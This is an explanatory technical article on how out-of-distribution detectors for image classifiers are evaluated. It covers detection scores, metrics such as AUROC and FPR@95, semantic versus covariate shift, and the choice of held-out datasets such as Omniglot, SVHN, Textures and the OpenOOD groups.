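# Testing out-of-distribution detectors on unseen classes: what Omniglot, SVHN, Textures and ImageNet-O measure

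## How rejection of unseen classes is tested

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an image belongs to none of the classes a classifier has learned. Image classifiers learn a fixed list of classes, such as the ten in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, or the thousand in ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection. In use, they also receive images of things not on the list. A system that detects such an image could ask a person, move to a safe state, or decline to predict (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*).

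Researchers call an image in-distribution (ID) when it shows one of the trained classes and comes from the same source as the training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images are the ones the system should reject. A detector combines a classifier with a numerical score s(x) and a threshold. It accepts an image x if s(x) reaches the threshold and rejects it otherwise. A higher score usually means "more in-distribution", though some papers flip the sign.

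A plain classifier needs this addition because of how its last step works. The final layer produces one number per class, the logit fₖ(x) for class k, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

These probabilities always add up to 1 across the trained classes, so none is left for "something else". A classifier of cats and dogs that receives a photograph of a house divides its probability between cat and dog. An even split would be a warning sign, but even splits are rare because the exponential turns a lead of 5 in the logits into odds of about 148 to 1. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% in its predictions on random noise.

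### The protocol

The test that the field still uses comes from the same paper. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that confidence on out-of-distribution images is misleadingly high but tends to be lower than confidence on in-distribution images. A detector can use that difference even if the confidence means little on its own.

1. Train a classifier on the training images of one dataset. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 of them.
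2. Set aside that dataset's test images, 10,000 for CIFAR-10, as the ID images.
3. Take a second dataset with different classes as the OOD test set, and resize its images to fit the classifier. For CIFAR-10 the authors used SUN, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene.
4. Run both sets through the classifier and compute one score per image.
5. Measure how well the scores separate the two sets.

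Researchers can test whether a detector rejects unseen classes without collecting new data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and explains that they re-purposed existing datasets because earlier work on anomalies had often relied on poor or proprietary data. Any laboratory could then run the same comparison, such as Omniglot's handwritten characters against digits, or scenes against objects.

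The simple confidence score did well. It was higher for a random CIFAR-10 image than for a random SUN image 95% of the time. For CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, the figure was 91%. The score separated digits from notMNIST, a set of letters in printed typefaces, less well, at 85%.

The paper is inconsistent about whether its scores count all ID test images or only those the classifier got right. Its listed chance levels suggest that only the correctly classified images were counted. Against Gaussian noise, ID images made up 49% of the test for CIFAR-10 but 43% for CIFAR-100, whose classifier misclassified about a fifth of its test images. Leaving out misclassified images raises the score a little, since they tend to get lower confidence.

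### Five scores

Much of the research since then has kept the protocol and changed the score. The most popular new scores are post-hoc, which means researchers compute them from a trained classifier without retraining it. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared twenty-one of them, but a reader who knows five can follow most of the literature.

The baseline is Hendrycks and Gimpel's own, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It reads the classifier's confidence in its top class:

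s(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x)

The maximum logit reads the same winning class one step earlier, before the softmax divides by the total:

s(x) = maxₖ fₖ(x)

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the maximum logit because MSP works less well when there are many classes. ImageNet-1K contains many classes that look alike. Given a clear photograph of a dog whose breed is hard to identify, a classifier divides the probability among several breeds, so the MSP is low even though the dog is ID. Logits don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the logits for several breeds can all be high. With CIFAR-10, where classes are few and distinct, the change raised the average result by only 0.14 percentage points. With an ImageNet-1K classifier and Textures, a dataset of surface patterns, as the OOD test set, it raised the share of correctly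 ordered pairs from 80% to 87%.

The energy score adds up evidence from all the logits:

s(x) = log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

This score is the negative of the energy defined in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), with the temperature parameter set to 1. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy score behaves like a smoothed maximum logit. The logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be high for ID images, so the subtraction cancels much of the useful signal. Suppose a three-class model gives logits of 12, 5 and 4 for one image and 8, 1 and 0 for another. The gaps between logits are identical, so MSP is 99.9% for both images, but the energy scores are about 12 and 8. In a real example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 image and an image from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99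 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

The remaining two scores ignore the logits and read the features: the vector h(x) that the second-to-last layer passes to the final one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μₖ of each training class and a single covariance matrix C that all classes share. Their Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance to the closest class mean:

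s(x) = −minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it, so a small departure in a direction where they vary little counts for as much as a large one where they vary a lot. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, this basic version rejected 54.5% of SVHN images, compared with 32.5% for MSP. The full version rejected 96.4%, but it also perturbs the input and combines several layers with weights fitted on validation samples.

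A class mean with a shared covariance is a good summary only if the features of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test of that assumption and found that it failed. Their nearest-neighbour score drops it. They scale every feature vector to length 1, writing z(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, store the vectors of the training images, and measure the distance from a new image to its nth closest stored vector z₍ₙ₎:

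s(x) = −‖z(x) − z₍ₙ₎‖

For CIFAR-10 they used n = 50. The score reads how densely the training images populate the neighbourhood of the new one.

### Measuring the separation

A deployed detector needs a threshold. Sun and colleagues describe the common practice of choosing the value at which the detector accepts a high share of ID images, typically 95%. This requires no OOD data. The corresponding metric, FPR@95, is the share of OOD images the detector accepts at that threshold, so lower is better.

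AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, with ties counting half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 50%, and one that separates ID from OOD images perfectly has an AUROC of 100%.

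Suppose five ID images score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and five OOD images score 0.92, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30. The top two ID images outscore all five OOD images, the next two outscore four each, and the last outscores three. The ID image scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible ID-OOD pairs, so AUROC is 84%. Accepting at least 95% of the five ID images means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 0.60. Two of the five OOD images score above it, so FPR@95 is 40%.

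The third common metric, AUPR, is the area under the precision-recall curve. It requires choosing which set counts as positive. If ID is positive, precision is the share of accepted images that are ID, and recall is the share of ID images that are accepted. In the example, the ID images take ranks 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7. Precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/7. The average of these values, a standard estimate of the area, is 85.3%.

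If the OOD set grows to fifty images, with ten at each of the five old scores, AUPR falls to 54.3% even though the detector is no better or worse than before. By the time it accepts the third ID image, it has also accepted ten OOD images instead of one, so precision at that point drops from 3/4 to 3/13.

| ID : OOD images | AUROC | FPR@95 | AUPR, ID positive (chance) | AUPR, OOD positive (chance) |
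|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 : 5 | 84% | 40% | 85.3% (50%) | 88.5% (50%) |
| 5 : 50 | 84% | 40% | 54.3% (9.1%) | 98.4% (90.9%) |
| 50 : 5 | 84% | 40% | 98.1% (90.9%) | 68.6% (9.1%) |

AUROC and FPR@95 don't depend on the ratio of ID to OOD images because they are computed from rates within each set. AUPR does depend on it because precision combines counts from both sets. Its chance level is the share of positives in the test, and an AUPR reported without that level is close to meaningless. Hendrycks and Gimpel report both. For CIFAR-10 against SUN, they give an AUPR of 89% where chance is 33% with ID images as positives, and 97% where chance is 67% with OOD images as positives. In the ImageNet-1K and Textures test by Hendrycks and colleagues, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 87% but an AUPR of only 36%. This can happen if the OOD images, which that paper treats as positives, were a small minority.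 AUPR is the more informative metric when the ratio of ID to OOD images in the test matches the ratio in use, but the ratio in use is rarely known.

AUROC and FPR@95 can also rank two detectors differently. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with Textures as the OOD test set, Liu and colleagues found that replacing MSP with the energy score improved FPR@95, lowering it from 59.3% to 52.8%, but worsened AUROC, which fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. Energy did better at the one threshold used for FPR@95 and worse on average across the others.

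Differing conventions about which class is positive cause further confusion, even within one project. OpenOOD is a widely used code library that runs many detectors on common datasets. For its first release, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats ID images as positive, while for the next release, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD images as positive. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it does affect FPR@95. Read literally, FPR@95 under the newer convention is the share of ID images the detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD images. For the ten invented scores, that is 60% instead of 40%.

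### Semantic shift and covariate shift

All of these metrics measure how far apart two sets of scores are. They don't show why, and the sets can differ in more than one way. Here P is the distribution of images x and labels y in training, and Q is their distribution in the test. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) distinguish two cases in *ImageNet-OOD*.

Semantic shift is a change in what the images show. The training classes Y and the test classes Y′ do not overlap (Y ∩ Y′ = ∅), so every test image belongs to a class that had probability zero in training.

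Covariate shift is a change in how the images look or were collected, with the classes unchanged. Formally, P(x) ≠ Q(x) while P(y | x) = Q(y | x), and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses the same definition. For example, a sketch of a dog differs from the photographs in a training set, but "dog" is still the right label.

The inequality P(x) ≠ Q(x) cannot by itself distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a change in the distribution of labels also changes the distribution of images, because new classes look different. A detector that measures only how unusual an image is will therefore respond to either shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes and gives each its own use. A semantic detector should flag a bicycle if the training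 data contained none, while a covariate detector should flag that night has fallen, because the classifier may perform worse even though the objects are familiar.

A detector of unseen classes is supposed to reject images only for semantic differences, meaning differences in class. Zhang and colleagues state that a blurry dog is still ID and that the classifier should still call it a dog. In some of their tests, they add blurred, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the ID side, a setting called full-spectrum detection. Rejecting these images counts as an error, even if caution seems sensible.

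The line between semantic and covariate shift is less sharp than the formulas suggest, because it depends on what counts as the same class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky note that a classifier trained only on "dog" and "vehicle" may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle", so a cat is arguably an unfamiliar-looking member of a known class. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) counts dogs of breeds missing from the training set as OOD. Under the class-based definition, these dogs are ID because "dog" is a known class, and the shift is covariate.

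### Near and far

OOD test sets that closely resemble the training data are called near-OOD, and those that hardly resemble it are called far-OOD. Researchers agree on this general idea but less on what to measure. In the first OpenOOD release, near sets have only semantic shift, while far sets also have an obvious covariate shift. Version 1.5 sorts the CIFAR test sets by content, with photographs of other objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet-1K's thousand classes leave no clear boundary in meaning, so Zhang and colleagues classified datasets as near if they were hard for detectors.

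There is also a numerical measure, the confusion log probability. To compute it, *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) runs the OOD images through an ensemble of classifiers, averages the probability they assign to a given ID class, and takes the logarithm. A strongly negative value means the classifiers hardly ever mistake the OOD images for that class. For MNIST digits against FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, the values were between −7.26 and −7.15. The paper classes this pair as far-OOD because the values exceed its cut-off of 6.5 in magnitude. The first OpenOOD release lists the same pair as near-OOD because the two datasets have similar plain backgrounds.

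The label strongly affects results. The table shows the AUROC Zhang and colleagues measured for each of the five scores, averaged over the datasets in each group.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
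| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |

With ImageNet-1K, the nearest-neighbour score beats MSP by five points on far-OOD sets and loses to it by five on near-OOD sets, so which one looks better depends on the choice of OOD test set. The gap between the near and far results on ImageNet deserves some caution, because the authors sorted those datasets by difficulty. When they sorted by content, the far group was not always easier. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, MSP reached 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group.

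### Two changes at once

Step 3 of the protocol takes new classes from a second dataset. That dataset also differs from the first in its cameras or scanners, image sizes, compression, framing and selection of images. Swapping the dataset therefore changes the image source as well as the classes.

One detector might respond only to class and give a low score to anything outside the training list. Another might respond only to traces of the source, such as sharpness or colour balance. If the two datasets differ in those traces, both detectors reach an AUROC of 100%. In use, however, the source detector would accept an unknown object photographed in the familiar way and reject a known object from a new camera. To tell the detectors apart, a researcher needs to test new classes from the old source and old classes from a new source, both of which the standard test leaves out.

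Zhang and colleagues dropped two formerly popular OOD test sets, resized versions of the LSUN scene collection and of Tiny ImageNet, because obvious artefacts in the images made detection trivial. They also included in every near-OOD group at least one dataset from the same source as the ID images. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the larger Tiny Images collection.

Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for OOD images within the ImageNet-1K validation set. They found 655 images that show none of the thousand classes and were included because of labelling errors. Every combination of classifier and detector they tried had an FPR@95 of at least 51%. Sharing a source with the in-distribution images probably explains only part of this difficulty, because human labellers had also mistaken these images for a known class.

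*Generalized ODIN* (2020) separates the effect of new classes from that of a new style. It uses DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same 345 classes in six styles, including photographs and sketches. The classes were split into two halves, and photographs of the first half served as ID data. Detectors were tested on photographs of the second half (new classes), sketches of the first half (new style) and sketches of the second half (both). Across four detectors, images that differed in both class and style were the easiest to detect, followed by those that differed only in style, and then those that differed only in class. The usual test, which takes its unseen classes from another dataset, changes class and source together and so corresponds to the easiest of the three cases.

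## Choosing held-out datasets for a given training set

A good OOD test set shares no classes with the training set and hasn't been used to train or tune the detector. Its images have about the same resolution and format as the training images, which helps limit the differences other than class, so that the detector can't identify them by size or colour alone.

The first condition applies to a pair of datasets, so a dataset that fails it for one classifier can meet it for another. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) ruled out STL-10, a collection of object photographs, as an OOD test set for CIFAR-10 because the two share nine of their ten classes, but they kept it for a classifier of SVHN house numbers.

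The second condition usually requires some processing. MNIST digits are greyscale and 28 pixels wide, CIFAR photographs are in colour and 32 pixels wide, and many other datasets have larger images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) shrank Omniglot's handwritten characters to 28 × 28 pixels to suit an MNIST classifier. Rescaling makes images fit the network but doesn't make them look like the training images, and it can introduce artefacts.

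Published tests have broken the third condition, though it may seem too obvious to state. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (2019) proposes a network with two classification heads, trained to give different outputs for unlabelled images. Those images were the same ID and OOD test images later used to score the detector. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and scenes from LSUN as the OOD test set, the detector had an FPR@95 of 0.5%, compared with 34.9% for an earlier method, ODIN.

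OpenOOD v1.5 keeps the classes in its OOD training, validation and test images separate. In the first release, the training and test classes overlapped, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. Separate classes may not be enough if the training outliers still resemble the test images. For CIFAR classifiers, v1.5 supplies training outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, none of which appears in the OOD test sets, but one of those test sets, Tiny ImageNet, is a subset of ImageNet. Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly across the classes when it sees such outliers, reached an AUROC of 88.3% on CIFAR-100's near group, the best of any method and eight points above MSP. On the far group, whose images look less like the outliers, it reached 81.4%, and several methods trained without outliers did better.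 Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD result to the resemblance between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet.

### Why researchers reuse old datasets

The same few held-out datasets keep coming up mainly because they already existed. Rozumnyi and colleagues observe that the choice of OOD classes is often arbitrary, and that researchers reuse whole datasets whenever the class lists don't intersect. Textures, for example, began as a dataset for research on recognising textures and now serves as an OOD test set for both CIFAR and ImageNet classifiers.

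Building a new OOD set is slow. To find their 655 OOD images, Rozumnyi and colleagues had annotators check 2,597 candidates using reverse image search and side-by-side comparison with similar ImageNet classes. The annotators could not settle on a label for 980 of the candidates. Less checking is needed when the classes are far apart. For example, we can be confident without inspecting SVHN's 26,032 test images of house numbers that they contain no frogs. Existing datasets are easiest to reuse as far-OOD sets because the risk of overlap grows as their classes get closer to the training classes.

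With so many datasets available, papers made different choices. Zhang and colleagues charted which training and held-out datasets were paired in more than 100 papers from the main machine-learning and computer-vision conferences, and found no consistent pattern. Yang and colleagues complain in the paper on the first OpenOOD release that some methods report results only on the datasets where they do well. They add that scores on some popular tests had passed 99%, which left nothing worth improving. Their remedy was OpenOOD, which provides a fixed list of OOD test sets for each training set.

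### The customary pairings

The table lists the groups in OpenOOD v1.5. That release has no MNIST test, so the MNIST row follows the first release, which gives no counts for notMNIST and FashionMNIST. The counts are the number of test images left after removing those that show known classes.

| Training set (training / test images) | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 / 10,000) | notMNIST, FashionMNIST | Textures (5,640), CIFAR-10 (10,000), Tiny ImageNet (10,000), Places365 (36,500) |
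| CIFAR-10 (50,000 / 10,000) | CIFAR-100 (10,000), Tiny ImageNet (about 8,800) | MNIST (10,000), SVHN (26,032), Textures (5,640), Places365 (35,195) |
| CIFAR-100 (50,000 / 10,000) | CIFAR-10 (10,000), Tiny ImageNet (about 7,500) | MNIST (10,000), SVHN (26,032), Textures (5,640), Places365 (35,195) |
| ImageNet-1K (1.2 million / 50,000) | SSB-hard (49,000), NINCO (5,879) | iNaturalist (10,000), Textures (5,640), OpenImage-O (about 17,000) |

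Places365 contains photographs of scenes. Tiny ImageNet contains shrunken ImageNet photographs from 200 classes, and is unrelated to Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR was drawn from. SSB-hard covers 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf and colleagues picked the NINCO images by hand. iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals, and OpenImage-O is a selection from Open Images, a large general collection.

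Version 1.5 also sets aside a tenth of each ID test set, 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, and 1,763 from OpenImage-O for choosing a detector's settings. The final scores therefore use slightly fewer images than the table lists.

The near-OOD and far-OOD groups have changed between releases. For ImageNet-1K, the first release treated iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O and a set of species photographs as near-OOD. Version 1.5 moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far group because detectors did well on them. It left out ImageNet-O, whose images had been selected to fool one classifier. The two near groups have no dataset in common, so a "near-OOD" result on ImageNet-1K from 2022 can't be compared with one from 2023. The CIFAR groups changed less, with SVHN replacing FashionMNIST in the far group. Omniglot is in neither release, although it was one of the earliest held-out datasets used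 with MNIST.

### Where the pairings came from

Most of the sets in the table entered the field one paper at a time. After Hendrycks and Gimpel's first experiments, the most influential addition came with ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant published in 2018. ODIN changes MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, and it shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence. If pₖ(x; T) is the softmax probability computed from fₖ(x)/T, and ε is the size of the shift, the score is

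x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log maxₖ pₖ(x; T))

s(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x̂; T)

To test CIFAR classifiers, Liang and colleagues took 10,000 images from Tiny ImageNet and 10,000 from LSUN, which covers ten kinds of scene. They made two 32 × 32 pixel versions of each set, one by taking random crops and the other by shrinking whole images. Later papers reused all four sets.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) introduced Outlier Exposure and tested it on a broader suite. For CIFAR classifiers, the suite included Textures, SVHN, Places365, LSUN, the other CIFAR dataset and several kinds of synthetic noise. OpenOOD v1.5 uses Textures, SVHN and Places365, along with MNIST, as its far group for CIFAR.

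Later work on ImageNet-1K followed a 2021 paper by Huang and Li, which introduced MOS, a detector that sorts classes into broader groups, and tested it on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. OpenOOD v1.5 kept iNaturalist and Textures but dropped the scene collections, SUN and Places. Researchers who later inspected the popular out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet found images of known classes in many of them.

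### Traces left by resizing

Shrinking a photograph to 32 × 32 pixels discards most of its information. Careful resizing routines average neighbouring pixels, which leaves a smooth image, while cruder ones keep a few pixels and skip the rest, which leaves jagged edges and speckle. If the training images are smooth and the OOD images are speckled, a detector can reject the OOD images for their speckle, regardless of what they show.

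Tack and colleagues (2020) identified this fault in ODIN's resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet sets and made corrected versions, LSUN-FIX and ImageNet-FIX, with a different resizing routine. Comparing a detector's scores on the old and corrected versions gives a rough idea of how much of its original score came from the resizing.

The two resized sets were already widely used when OpenOOD v1.5 dropped them. Several papers in Zhang and colleagues' survey used them, and so did PyTorch-OOD, a rival code library, as of May 2023. The cropped versions avoid shrinking, but a 32 × 32 patch from a large photograph may show only a bit of wall or sky, so a detector that rejects it has not necessarily recognised an unfamiliar scene.

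### Class lists that overlap

A pairing can also fail the first condition. In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) thought Tiny ImageNet a somewhat more sensible held-out dataset for CIFAR-10 than images of scenes or house numbers, since both datasets show objects. However, they found that the two share dogs, cats, frogs and birds. A detector that accepts a Tiny ImageNet Chihuahua as a dog is right, but the usual test counts this as an error.

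Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the overlap. They first marked every image in a matching class as known. Six dog breeds in Tiny ImageNet, such as golden retriever and standard poodle, matched CIFAR-10's "dog", and three classes matched "cat". They then searched the remaining classes for images that showed a known object under another label.

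| OOD dataset | Test images | Known classes, CIFAR-10 classifier | Known classes, CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 (12%) | 2,502 (25%) |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 (0.02%) | 2,429 (24%) |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 (3.6%) | 2,727 (7.5%) |
| SVHN | 26,032 | 0 | 0 |
| Textures | 5,640 | 0 | 0 |

Whether LSUN is a suitable held-out dataset depends on the training set. Almost none of its images show CIFAR-10 classes, but nearly a quarter show CIFAR-100 classes. CIFAR-100 has classes such as "bed" and "bridge", and LSUN includes images of bedrooms and bridges.

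Yang and colleagues then moved the known-class images to the ID side and reran three published detectors, using the networks their developers had released. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet. The last row is the two-headed network from *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*.

| Detector | FPR@95, original | FPR@95, re-sorted | AUROC, original | AUROC, re-sorted |
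|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.46% | 55.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% |
| Energy | 1.56% | 50.6% | 99.5% | 90.4% |
| Two-headed network | 0.01% | 68.6% | 99.9% | 88.9% |

The original scores were too good for detectors that responded only to class. Such a detector would accept about 95% of the known-class images in Tiny ImageNet, just as it accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. The known-class images made up 12% of the OOD test set, so its FPR@95 would have been about 11% or higher. All three detectors scored far below that, so they must have been rejecting Tiny ImageNet's dogs and cats along with everything else from that dataset.

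The FPR@95 after re-sorting fits the same explanation. The ID side now holds 11,207 images, so accepting 95% of them means accepting 10,647. Even a detector that accepts all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images must also accept 647 of the 1,207 images that moved, or 54%. If it can't tell the moved images from the rest of Tiny ImageNet, it will accept about 54% of the rest too. ODIN and the energy score had an FPR@95 close to this figure.

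The AUROC figures fit less well. The same source-only detector would still have an AUROC of about 95%, well above all three results. For ODIN, the reported 88.8% is slightly lower than re-sorting alone could produce, even if every relocated image scored below every remaining one. Something else probably changed between the two tests, perhaps how the Tiny ImageNet images were resized, so the overlap, though real, may not account for the whole fall.

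OpenOOD simply deleted the known-class images. This stops the test from penalising correct answers, but it also removes the check on whether a detector accepts an image of a known class, such as a dog, from an unfamiliar source. The deletion may also be incomplete for CIFAR-100. Both releases describe the same Places365 set as for CIFAR-10, with 1,305 images removed, but the 2021 count found 2,727 images of CIFAR-100 classes. If the descriptions are accurate, at least 1,422 images of known classes remain in the CIFAR-100 far group, about 4% of its Places365 images.

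### How the pairing changes the ranking

The best detector can differ from one pairing of training and held-out datasets to another, even when each pairing is sound. Tajwar and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and tested each against up to six other datasets. After they excluded pairs that shared many classes, 16 remained. They used the same network design and a standard training recipe throughout, and allowed no tuning on OOD images.

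The Mahalanobis score had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs and beat ODIN on 12. ODIN beat MSP on 14. This order changed when the authors trained on only a tenth of each training set. ODIN then beat Mahalanobis on 13 pairs, and MSP beat Mahalanobis on 9. The authors attribute the change to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images.

They also built two artificial datasets of points in a plane to show that such reversals don't depend on implementation details. In the first, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from its boundary, so MSP gave every OOD point higher confidence than every ID point, for an AUROC of 0%. A score based on the distance to the nearest training point reached 100%. In the second dataset, the OOD points lie close to the boundary,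 where confidence is low, but also near a few stray training points. MSP reached 100% and the distance score 32.5%. Each score relies on an assumption about where unfamiliar images will fall, and the choice of OOD test set determines whether that assumption holds.

The 16 pairs are imperfect evidence. Six of them use ODIN's resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet sets, which have the faults described above. Tiny ImageNet was also kept as a partner for both CIFAR datasets despite some similar classes, partly because earlier papers had used it. Counting wins also treats a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 10 points.

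OpenOOD v1.5 supports the main conclusion with cleaner data and nearly 40 methods. ASH, which deletes most of a late layer's activations before computing a score, had the highest far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K, at 95.7%, compared with 85.2% for MSP. On CIFAR-10's far-OOD group, ASH reached only 78.5%, while MSP reached 90.7%. The two benchmarks also used different networks, so the pairing of training and held-out datasets may not be the only cause of the reversal. Still, researchers who tested ASH only on ImageNet would have reached the opposite conclusion from those who tested it only on CIFAR-10.

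### Pairings in current use

By 2025 and 2026, many papers were using the OpenOOD lists. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) presents the CIFAR groups as the popular choice. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) and *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) both use the v1.5 groups for the two CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-1K. Pasarkar and Dieng tuned their detector's settings on images of random noise instead of real OOD images. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) starts from the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K groups to study what detectors gain from being fitted on OOD data.

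Older pairings are still used alongside these. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* lists MNIST with FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and ImageNet with iNaturalist or ImageNet-O as common choices for basic research. Its far group for CIFAR-10 still contains FashionMNIST, as in the first OpenOOD release.

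## Omniglot and the alternative of holding out classes from the same dataset

Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters that researchers use as an OOD test set for classifiers of MNIST digits. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum released it in 2015 to study one-shot learning, or learning a new concept from a single example (*The Omniglot challenge*, 2019). It has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. According to the dataset's page, *Omniglot data set for one-shot learning*, 20 people drew each character online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The machine-learning library TensorFlow splits the 32,460 images into a training set of 19,280 and a test set of 13,180. The images are black and white and 105 pixels wide. *Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised* (2026) classes 15 of the alphabets as fictional or modern and the rest as historical scripts.

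*Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data* (2020) notes that people often describe Omniglot as a transposed MNIST. MNIST has 10 classes with about 6,000 training images each, while Omniglot has 1,623 classes with 20 images each. Twenty images are too few to train an ordinary classifier, but this doesn't matter in an OOD test, where the detector only has to reject the characters. The large number of classes helps, because a detector can't do well by happening to reject one or two shapes.

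Omniglot is a suitable OOD test set for a digit classifier because its images, like those of digits, show a single handwritten symbol on a plain background. Replacing digits with Omniglot characters therefore appears at first to change little besides the symbols. For this reason, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) calls Omniglot one of the challenging OOD test sets for MNIST.

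### Results with a digit classifier

Hendrycks and Gimpel used Omniglot in their first experiments, along with four other OOD test sets. Of the four, notMNIST was the most similar to Omniglot. It contains the letters A to J from publicly available computer fonts. About 19,000 of its images were cleaned by hand, and roughly 0.5% of their labels are wrong. Another 500,000 were not cleaned, and about 6.5% of their labels are wrong. These errors do little harm in an OOD test, since a B labelled as a D is still not a digit.

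The classifier was a small three-layer network with a test error of 1.7%. The table shows how well its MSP separated digits from the images in each OOD set, and the classifier's average confidence on those images.

| OOD test set | AUROC | AUPR, OOD positive (chance) | Mean confidence on OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99% | 98% (50%) | 83% |
| Omniglot | 96% | 96% (48%) | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 in black and white | 95% | 95% (50%) | 87% |
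| Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% (50%) | 91% |
| notMNIST | 85% | 88% (50%) | 92% |

How strange an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how confident a classifier will be. MSP separated Omniglot from the MNIST digits better than it separated Gaussian noise or printed letters, even though Omniglot's handwriting looks more like MNIST than noise does. The higher the classifier's mean confidence on a dataset, the lower the AUROC, as expected when the score is the confidence itself.

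Later results also cast doubt on Omniglot's reputation as a hard test. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, MSP had nearly the same AUROC on Omniglot (97.6%) as on FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing (98.1%). The Mahalanobis score did much better on Omniglot, with 97.4% against 86.9% on FashionMNIST.

A detector with a high AUROC can still make poor decisions at a chosen threshold. *Dynamic Against Dynamic* (2024) tests open-set recognition, in which a system must name the known images and reject the unknown ones, on 10,000 MNIST digits and 10,000 Omniglot characters. Its metric, macro-F1, combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results over the ten digits and "unknown". A softmax classifier scored 59.5%, and two methods built for the task, OpenMax and CROSR, scored 68.0% and 79.3%.

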